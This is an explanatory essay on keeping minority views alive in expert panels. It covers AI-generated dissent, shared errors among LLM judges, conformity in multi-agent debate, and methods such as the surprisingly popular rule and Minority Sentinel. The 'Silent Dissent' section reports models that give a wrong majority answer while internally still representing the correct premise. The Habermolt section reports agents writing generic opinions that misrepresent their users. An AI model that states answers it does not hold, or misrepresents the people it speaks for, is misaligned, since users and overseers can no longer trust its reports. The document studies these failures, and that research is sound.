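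Average opinion became more moderate in most of the groups whose AI brought in missing views. When the AI looked for common ground instead, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, including one that had started with three of its four members against the policy. If people mostly agree, an AI that looks for common ground will find little besides the view they share, so it may strengthen that view.

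Participants rated the steelmanning AI higher for bringing in new arguments and prompting them to reconsider (5.17 against 3.98). The difference was smaller for reducing the pressure to fit in (4.50 against 3.86). Xia and colleagues suggest that a simulated person has less social influence than a real one. With only four groups, the results justify a larger trial but don't show that the method works. A more moderate group also isn't necessarily better informed. If the majority is right, an AI that always adds opposing arguments could move the group away from the right answer.

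AI can also prompt people to work out the opposing view for themselves. The chatbot in Revel's trial, which led to better group discussions, spent seven minutes asking people to separate what they knew from what they assumed and to imagine how an opponent would reason. About 30% of them changed their rating of the policy before meeting their group, compared with 17% of people who had watched an unrelated video.

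After the discussion, though, opinions had converged most in the groups that used the chatbot. The distance between the two most opposed members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 in groups that reflected alone and 0.37 in groups that watched the video. Attempts to build consensus also raise the score on the index of discussion quality, so a high score doesn't mean that dissenters kept their views. In groups where everyone started on the same side, the chatbot didn't improve the discussion.

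This convergence could be good, since people had thought harder about their reasons. But a tool can make people more understanding toward dissenters and still reduce dissent. A panel that uses such a chatbot should record each expert's estimate before and after the chatbot conversation, and again after the discussion.

### Noise and false reassurance

One criticism of synthetic dissent is that it doesn't help a group tell flawed plans from sound ones. An AI that objects after every eight messages is as likely to object to a sound plan as to a flawed one. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw. After the AI objects to a plan, the chance that the plan is flawed is still 10%. If the objection comes from a human colleague who objects to half of all flawed plans but only one sound plan in twenty, the chance rises to about 53%. Having the AI object only when a group agrees too quickly helps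 a little, but its objection is then evidence of a hasty discussion rather than a flawed plan.

What the AI writes can still be valuable if somebody can check it. For example, "Do the two systems share a power line?" is a good question whether a person or an AI asks it. But an LLM can produce a plausible objection to almost anything, and experts who have looked into several baseless ones may stop checking.

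More seriously, a group may feel it has heard the other side when it has only heard an imitation. Participants in the experiments with seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI argued back, though most decisions still went the seniors' way. Nemeth's participants came up with more arguments for their own view after hearing a devil's advocate. Business Standard's *Book Extract* warns that without sincere dissent the exercise becomes "a mere formality". Some institutions' permanent dissent units could become one too.

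An AI's objection could help people resist a majority by showing that disagreement is allowed, as even a mistaken dissenter did for Asch's subjects. The evidence for this is thin so far. Juniors felt less marginalized when an AI offered counterarguments, but they didn't write more.

Lee and colleagues propose requiring each member to write a short reply to the AI's objection, or update their rating, before the group votes. This makes an objection harder to ignore, although people can still reply without thinking. The book extract recommends giving experts different areas of knowledge to represent instead of appointing artificial dissenters. The minister could ask one expert to read every accident report from similar plants. Any disagreement from that expert would then be based on evidence rather than on an instruction to disagree.

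A panel can use AI both to argue for the minority and to speak for it, provided that its report keeps the two apart. An AI's argument isn't a minority view until an expert on the panel holds it. The report could list the AI's objections separately, with the experts' replies. If an expert finds one convincing, the report should move it to the section on dissent and include that expert's probability and reasons.

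## Panels of AI models that share the same errors

AI models can also replace the experts on a panel. Developers already use panels of LLMs to grade other models' work, discuss medical cases and simulate policy debates. Suppose the minister asks ten AI models about the catastrophe instead of ten experts, and all ten answer 0.1%. If the models tend to go wrong on the same questions, their answers may amount to fewer than two independent opinions.

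### How many opinions a panel is worth

Judges, human or AI, have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Statisticians measure this with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if the judges always err together. Suppose *n* judges each estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation *r*. The error of their average then has the variance

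σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For ten models with *r* = 0.6, the effective number is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. A thousand models with the same correlation would have an effective number of about 1.7.

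*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for averages of equally variable errors but only a rough guide to majority votes. Because the formula summarizes many questions, it can't show whether the one model that mentions a shared fault is right about this plant.

### Measurements of shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as *r* in the formula. Models from the same company were more likely to give the same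 wrong answer when both were wrong, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026) measured *r* in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the 0.02% that independence would predict. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, practically the same as the best single model.

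A panel of models that share errors can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling products for online shops, found that a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any single member.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task. That comparison favors people, because the majority label among the human annotators counted as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made wasn't counted as a mistake. Kohli's AI panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

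### When no model gives the minority answer

A panel of models can lose a minority answer because no model produces it, or because a model produces it but then switches to the majority's answer or is outvoted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the first a generation failure and the second a selection failure. A better voting rule can fix only selection failures because, as with the Habermas Machine, it can't choose an answer that no model wrote.

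*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models give answers with too little variety. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses to the same request from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, while responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto word for word.

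*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes this evidence and finds it weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But people also tend to compare time to a river, and nobody collected human answers to test whether models repeat each other more than people do.

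The reanalysis also suggests a way to get rarer answers. Among 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% of responses included a river, but the models came up with 37 different comparisons. Of these, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. The minister could therefore ask each model to list ways the catastrophe could happen before asking for a probability. A longer list will also contain more bad ideas, so an engineer would have to review it.

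### When a model gives in

In many AI panels, the models see each other's answers and then answer again, which developers call multi-agent debate. When a model changes its answer in such a debate, the other models may not be the cause. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On the roughly 1,000 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37% of their answers even when answering alone.

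When the copies could see each other's answers, they switched to another copy's answer in 29% of the cases where they had kept their own when reconsidering alone. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt. But exchanging reasons did not improve the group's majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the copies debated or reconsidered alone. The debate also used 57% more text.

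A lone dissenter with the right answer had little influence. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a model's four peers were right:

| Peers with the right answer | Model's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

One correct peer added about 8 percentage points, and a second added 47. But among copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer.

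In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied small teams of models solving logic puzzles about who is lying. Models that started a round in a wrong majority usually did not switch to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made that switch 34.4% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made it only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. These corrections improved the final answers more than any other kind of change.

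In a study by Wu and colleagues, the share of six-character puzzles that models solved rose from 6% to 47% with debate. The study had no condition in which the models reconsidered alone, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the puzzle a second time.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that as AI agents talk, facts drop out of the discussion and the agents' stances become more alike.

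### What a model still represents after giving in

Asch could ask subjects who gave in what they had really seen, and researchers can look for traces of an AI model's original answer in its internal activity. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four small and mid-sized models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Each model answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Depending on the model, 8% to 90% of the agents that had first answered correctly gave in.

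To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, although nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Ni and Zou looked for this unstated premise with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers, and the lens translates the numbers from a middle layer into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce. The researchers counted how often the premise ranked among the top 100 entries, out of a vocabulary of 128,000 or more, as the model began its wrong answer, then subtracted how often an unrelated name from another question did.

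In agents that had given in to the majority, the original premise was in the top 100 more often than the unrelated name by 85 percentage points for one model, 22 and 24 points for two others, and 3 points for Llama 3.1. When the researchers hid the agent's own first answer from it, the gap was 25 to 43 points in all four models. So these agents often still worked out the premise of the right answer while giving the majority's answer.

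This resembles compliance, but a model can represent a premise without believing it, and may work out "Spain" just because the question calls for it. Ni and Zou also tried pushing the models' internal activity toward the premise. At the best setting, this restored the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases for the two Qwen models, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed toward an unrelated name. It had almost no effect on the other two models.

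A low reading doesn't show that a model was persuaded, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the premise nearly disappeared from the readout in three of the four models. The results also depend on the cutoff. Three of the models showed nothing when it was the top 10 instead of the top 100. The test works only on facts a model knows, which made up 3% to 9% of the main database.

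Reading the models' internal activity didn't produce better decisions. In free debates among copies of a model, Ni and Zou compared a vote based on the copies' stated answers with one based on the internal readout. After the first exchange, the vote based on stated answers was at least as accurate for all four models. The minister could use the readout to see that a consensus is weaker than it looks, but not to learn which answer is right.

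### How well the remedies work

In a close parallel to the sheet of paper in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, Ni and Zou compared agents that could see their own first answer, agents whose first answer was hidden, and agents that hadn't answered before hearing the others.

| Share that gave in to three wrong peers | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
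| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the models gave in less often when they answered first, but only if their answer stayed visible. Llama gave in more often when its own answer was visible, so developers have to test this remedy on the model they use.

Recording each model's first answer outside the conversation helps regardless of what the model does later, because the record shows which models changed their answers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) recommends recording the votes before combining them and recording how often the panel splits. Ten independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would have at least one dissenter on about 65% of them. If equally accurate advisers split much less often, they probably share errors.

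**Mixing vendors** reduces shared errors only slightly. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. At those correlations, a panel of ten is equivalent to 2.0 and 2.2 independent judges, respectively. With the SynthAVE correlations of 0.53 and 0.34, mixing vendors would raise the number from 1.7 to 2.5. The three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel all came from different companies.

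Mixing models adds more variety on questions of value. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes an AI council whose members each represent a different value perspective. In its child welfare scenario, the concentration of first choices on one option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% when each member ran on a different small model. But a more varied set of models can still all miss the same fact, such as the existence of a backup system.

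The evidence for hiding vote counts is indirect. Ni and Zou's experiment varied how many peers spoke, not whether the agent saw a count. A single wrong peer moved at most 10% of agents, far fewer than three did in most of the models. But three peers moved 25% of Gemma's agents, while five moved only 8%. Wu and colleagues found that showing models each other's confidence made no significant difference.

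Some panels push their members toward agreement. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reproduces the instructions of a medical panel that ranks earlier answers by confidence and tells the models to converge. The paper argues that agreement reached this way does not indicate whether the answer is correct.

Hao and colleagues told the fifth of agents most likely to switch answers to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction discourages dissenters from switching whether they are right or wrong.

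#### Reporting disagreement as a result

A panel can also stop treating disagreement as a failure. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, present a system for policymakers that reports a lack of consensus as a "first-class explainable output". It works in three steps:

1. An LLM proposes a list of stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a system of values. The user can also specify them.
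2. AI agents playing the stakeholders propose policies and object to each other's arguments. The software builds an argument map and uses Dung's method to find the proposals that survive.
3. The system reports each position with its reasons and assesses the proposals under several value systems, including the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

For the plant, KITA AI might produce a grid operator, a safety engineer and a nearby resident who never agree. The minister would learn what each position is based on. But all three characters may run on the same model, and if that model fails to identify the shared power line, so will the safety engineer. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later steps can't restore a perspective missing from the first list, and that the results are not a consultation with the public. They don't measure how well the system captures real disagreements.

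*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar design that first nudges stalled agents toward compromise, then passes any remaining disagreement to the human user. By then some agents may have given up their initial positions, so the user should see those too.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement among models is worth reporting. In Kohli's test, the majority was right 91% of the time when the panel was unanimous and only 63% of the time when at least one model disagreed. The minister can therefore use a split to decide which questions to take to human experts. The reasons for the disagreement also matter. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) lists the suppression of correct minority views as a failure to check for, but had to leave one system out of that check because the system only counts votes and gives no explanation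 of its decision.

### When many people rely on the same few models

Shared errors can also affect the separate decisions of people who never take part in the same panel. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each used an LLM to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers and randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, because good employers should agree about who is unqualified. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gets little benefit from applying to more employers.

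*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents represent people in deliberations. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions without asking the user again. It writes an opinion for the user, can propose group statements, and ranks the statements that all the agents have proposed. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement.

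Agents wrote more similar opinions on their own than after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied (0.747). Longer notes about a user didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that agents fill gaps in their notes with whatever the model would write for anyone.

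If the tenth expert joined Habermolt, the expert's agent might write that modern plants have reliable backup systems. The expert could correct this, and a weekly email points users to the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. A correction also affects only the agent's future contributions, so the expert would have to find and fix similar mistakes in past discussions one by one.

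Groups of AI agents also don't reliably predict how divided real people would be. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI agents given people's starting beliefs reached more agreement than the human groups had. In an exploratory study of a more subjective task, with only five groups, the agents reached less agreement than the human groups had.

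A panel of human experts can lose its independence in the same way if everyone consults the same chatbot. Suppose the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2 before they consult it, which makes ten of them worth about 3.6 independent judges. If the chatbot's advice raised the correlation to 0.6, they would be worth about 1.6, even if they never spoke to each other. The minister could record their estimates before and after they use a chatbot, and also ask them to note which model they used and what it changed.

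## Telling minorities who are right from cranks

If a tool keeps every minority view, most of the views it keeps will be mistaken. Some come from cranks, people who cling to a wrong idea whatever the evidence. Many more come from competent people who misread a report or made a calculation error. A minister using such a tool can't assume every dissenting view is likely to be true, so she needs a way to sort them.

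### How many warnings are right

Suppose that over the years the minister receives 1,000 warnings that contradict most experts, and 20 of the warnings are right. Her screening method passes 80% of the right warnings and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 980 |
| Passed | 16 | 98 |
| Rejected | 4 | 882 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings that pass the screen are right, about one in seven, and the screen rejects one in five of the right warnings. Adding a second screen that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would leave about 13 right warnings and 10 wrong ones, but together the two screens would reject 36% of the right warnings. Two real screens would probably share some mistakes, for example if both rely on reviewers trained in the same school of thought.

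The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all warnings that are right. The 2% here is invented. If it were 20%, two thirds of the warnings that passed the same screen would be right.

Famous stories make it seem that rejected ideas are often correct. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, concluded that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most of their colleagues rejected these ideas, but both men were largely right, though Wegener was wrong about what moves the continents. People retell these stories because the dissenters were right, and few remember the rejected theories that were false. The stories show that experts can reject a correct idea, but not how often rejected ideas are correct.

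### Track records

The most direct test of a dissenter is how well their earlier forecasts turned out. A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the tenth expert believes 20% and says so, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 0.1% to fit in would worsen it to about 0.20. A scoring rule therefore gives people a reason not to comply with the majority.

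A single question provides very little evidence of who forecasts better. Even if the tenth expert's estimate of 20% is exactly right, there is an 80% chance that the catastrophe won't happen and the other nine will score better. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. The tournament took nine months to collect that many. Cooke's weights are usually based on far fewer.

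A track record also measures a person's past accuracy, but the minister wants to know whether one claim is right. An expert with a poor record may be the only one who has read the accident report.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that needs no track record. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. An ordinary vote favors widely known evidence over evidence concentrated in small groups, a distinction Prelec explained in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*.

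Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who vote yes expect almost everyone to agree, while people who vote no expect to be outnumbered. On average, people predict more yes votes than there are, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

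Asking people how confident they are isn't enough to tell whether a minority is right. Prelec and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, ideal reasoners cast the same votes with the same confidence on both questions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
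|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In the model, 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania. Because it isn't, only 67% do. People know both rates but not which one applies, so they predict a yes vote between the two. The actual yes vote is lower than they predict, which shows that the correct answer is no.

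The same reasoning can screen out a well-known crank theory. If 2% of people say the Earth is flat and everyone expects 2% to say so, the answer isn't surprisingly popular.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the test most relevant to warnings, art professionals guessed the prices of paintings and other works. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so everyone has the same reason to guess low, and a vote counts that shared reason once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Disasters are also rare, so a panel voting on whether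 to expect one would probably have the same bias.

#### Later tests

The method has done less well at predicting the future. Lee, Danileiko and Vi applied it to American football in *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (2018). After they corrected a coding error, the method had picked 170 of 256 winners, slightly fewer than a majority vote of media experts.

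*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. Among all the students who predicted football games, the method did worse than the majority, with 51.4% right against 53.9%. Among students who had scored well on a football quiz, it slightly beat the majority (60.2% against 59.0%). It also beat the majority among politically knowledgeable people predicting US elections (82.7% against 79.6%) and basketball fans predicting games (67.3% against 65.9%). The method seems to need people who know the subject, and even then it improves accuracy by only about one to three percentage points.

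The method can go badly wrong on small panels. Suppose the minister asks her ten experts whether the risk is above 1%, and how many of the ten will say yes. Only one says yes. If the other nine predict zero yes votes and that expert predicts one, the average prediction is 1%, the actual share is 10%, and the method sides with the lone expert. It would side with a crank for the same reason, as long as the others didn't expect the crank's vote. If everyone predicts two yes votes, it sides with the nine. The answer then depends on how well the experts know their colleagues and has little to do with the backup system.

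*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler rule of trusting the side that better predicts the group's average estimate. On 50 statements about state capitals, this rule made 2 errors, compared with 24 for the majority. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) likewise uses people's predictions of others' forecasts to find experts who have no track record. However, the proof in Zhang and colleagues' paper assumes that people who know the answer are also better at predicting what others think. A crank who has heard the same objections for years would also do well on this test, because he knows what others think.

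### Rewarding honest answers

Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced, uses the same two questions to reward honesty. Each person's answer earns

ln(share of people who gave that answer / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose a survey asks a thousand engineers whether they have seen a backup system fail together with the main one. If 10% say yes and the predicted share is 5%, each yes earns ln 2, or about 0.69. If people predicted 95% for no and 90% say no, each no earns about −0.05.

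Prelec proves that, under the method's assumptions, telling the truth gives the best expected score even to people who think they are in the minority. The proof requires many respondents who start from shared beliefs, so it wouldn't cover a panel of ten. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method made people more honest in surveys where researchers knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed.

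That helps against compliance, since it gives the tenth expert a reason to say 20% instead of 1%. But it doesn't help identify cranks, because a crank who sincerely believes a false theory is also being honest.

#### Panels of language models

These methods need a minority that knows the truth and realizes that the majority will miss it. Panels of AI models often have no such minority. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open models in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asking each model every question 25 times. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On other question sets, reversing the rule worked no better than guessing. When the models forecast events that occurred after their training, every way of combining their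 answers performed at chance.

Stronger models might do better, but the rule would still be hard to use because nobody can tell in advance whether it will favor the right answer or the wrong one. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models review 871 pieces of code. Every version of truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but had 21% to 32% less calibration error, meaning the panel's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

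### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Some questions, such as how many people a policy saved, will never have a known answer to score forecasts against. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasters with good records into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the others to work hard and get close to the truth do best by doing the same.

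The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for coming close to the real outcomes. Another, the reciprocal scoring group, could win for coming close to the forecasts of a panel with outstanding records. A third group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that used people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes.

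The method is much less suitable for preserving dissent. Karger and colleagues admit that, under it, a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group probably hasn't seen it. To remedy this, they suggest large teams that share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%.

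On the minister's panel, each team would have five members and a 59% chance of missing the accident report. Even if one member found it, the team's median would stay at 0.1% unless that member persuaded two colleagues. The tenth expert would therefore earn more by writing 0.1% than 20%.

The panel can still use the idea if it asks each expert for their own estimate and their prediction of the others' median. An expert who estimates 20% and predicts 0.1% knows they disagree with the panel, and the organizers can ask them what they know that the others don't.

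### Looking at the warning instead of the person

The methods so far use votes, predictions and past scores, but a reader can also examine the content of a warning. A warning deserves more trust if it includes evidence the majority hasn't considered, makes a specific prediction, and can be defended against objections without changing its claim. The tenth expert's warning does well by these criteria, since the wiring plan resolved the objection about the old design. A warning that "something will go wrong eventually" would do poorly, because nobody could check it and no objection could count against it.

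Some evidence suggests that such features predict who is right. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) found that basic features of a study, such as its sample size and reported effect size, helped predict whether other researchers would get the same result. These signals can still mislead, because a crank may have a reply to everything and a correct dissenter may be bad at arguing.

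A check that someone can carry out is more useful than another round of argument. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three AI models 150 competition mathematics questions and, for each question, took a majority vote over 16 answers from each model. They then tried to correct the vote by having the same model either reason through the question eight more times or write eight programs to calculate the answer. The new answer replaced the old one only if enough of the eight attempts agreed on it.

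When at least six had to agree, the programs corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. More reasoning had almost no effect. Ma and Zhang caution that they didn't isolate running the programs as the cause of the improvement. A program can also run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Still, the result fits the minister's situation, where tracing the power line would settle more than asking the ten experts to think again.

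### Minority Sentinel

Some researchers have trained software to recognize when an outvoted AI model is right. This could make answers much more accurate, but it is hard to know which model to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of questions, while their majority vote was right on 84.3%. Chance alone could produce the first figure, since 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time if each question had four options.

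He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate each one for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions. The minority was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%.

The researchers turned each debate into 22 numbers. Some describe behavior, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it brought new arguments and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. Others describe how the votes changed. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied eight more by grading the arguments without seeing the right answer. A classifier built from decision trees then estimated the chance that the minority was right and overturned the majority if that chance exceeded a threshold.

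| | Right answers restored | Right answers lost | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

When Minority Sentinel overturned a majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. It achieved this accuracy by intervening only 48 times, and it left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. GPT-4o restored more right answers but did more harm than good. He et al. think this is because GPT-4o has the same blind spots as the models in the debate.

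#### How the researchers set the thresholds

He and colleagues never trained the classifier on the questions it was predicting, but they used the answers to those questions to choose the thresholds. For each of the six question sets, they tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 and kept the one that gave the largest gain without overturning more than 5% of correct majorities. They reported the gain on the same predictions.

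That makes the main result, a gain on all six sets, less impressive. A high enough threshold overturns almost nothing, so a search of this kind can nearly always avoid a loss. On one set, the search produced a threshold of 0.94, and the software overturned only one majority, correctly. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting, meaning that a threshold may suit these particular questions by luck. The best single threshold for all six sets gave a smaller gain of 1.08 points, and the researchers again chose it using the answers. Any single threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave some gain, which suggests that the debates contain a real signal.

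#### Questions without an answer key

Training the classifier and setting its threshold both require past disagreements with known answers. A ministry could collect engineering disputes that inspections have settled, then apply the trained classifier and threshold to open disputes. It would have to assume that dissenters who are right behave the same way in open disputes as in settled ones, and that dissenters who are wrong do too.

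It would also have to allow for a different share of minorities being right. Minority Sentinel overturned the majority in 22.3% of the cases where the minority was right and 1.8% of the cases where the minority was wrong. If only 2% of minorities were right instead of 25.5%, then at the same rates about 21% of its reversals would be correct, down from 81%.

In six of the software's nine wrong interventions, the minority was plainly mistaken but had held its position, offered seemingly independent arguments or sounded sure of itself, all of which human cranks do too. The software did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were correct and a minority could point to an arithmetic error. It did worst on common-sense questions, where several answers can sound reasonable. A dispute about the chance of a disaster is probably closer to the common-sense questions, except for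 the parts that somebody can check.

### Why rare catastrophes defeat most of these tests

Methods that learn from outcomes need enough of them to tell who was right. If the tenth expert puts the risk at 20% and the others put it at 0.1%, about 14 similar plants would have to get through the period safely before the record favored the lower figure by 20 to 1. If the dissenter had said 1%, it would take about 330 plants, and a new design may have only one.

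Acting on a correct warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. If the minister pays for separate power lines and nothing happens, the nine can say that nothing would have happened anyway. Methods that rely on people's predictions of each other's answers don't need outcomes, but they can fail if an entire field has overlooked the danger.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, face the same problem in forecasting threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow and good proxies for the outcome are hard to find. They suggest also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, such as which questions would be most informative and which explanations are most insightful. That could help a panel choose what to investigate, but it still relies on peers' judgment.

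There are partial substitutes for waiting.

**Near-term indicators** are events that will be settled soon and to which the two sides assign different probabilities. Suppose the tenth expert gives a 60% chance that both systems will lose power in next month's test, and the others give 2%. If the minister initially gives the tenth expert's theory a 10% chance of being right, she should raise that to 77% if both systems lose power and lower it to 4% otherwise. A forecast that both sides would make, such as "the plant will run normally this month", wouldn't help her judge between them.

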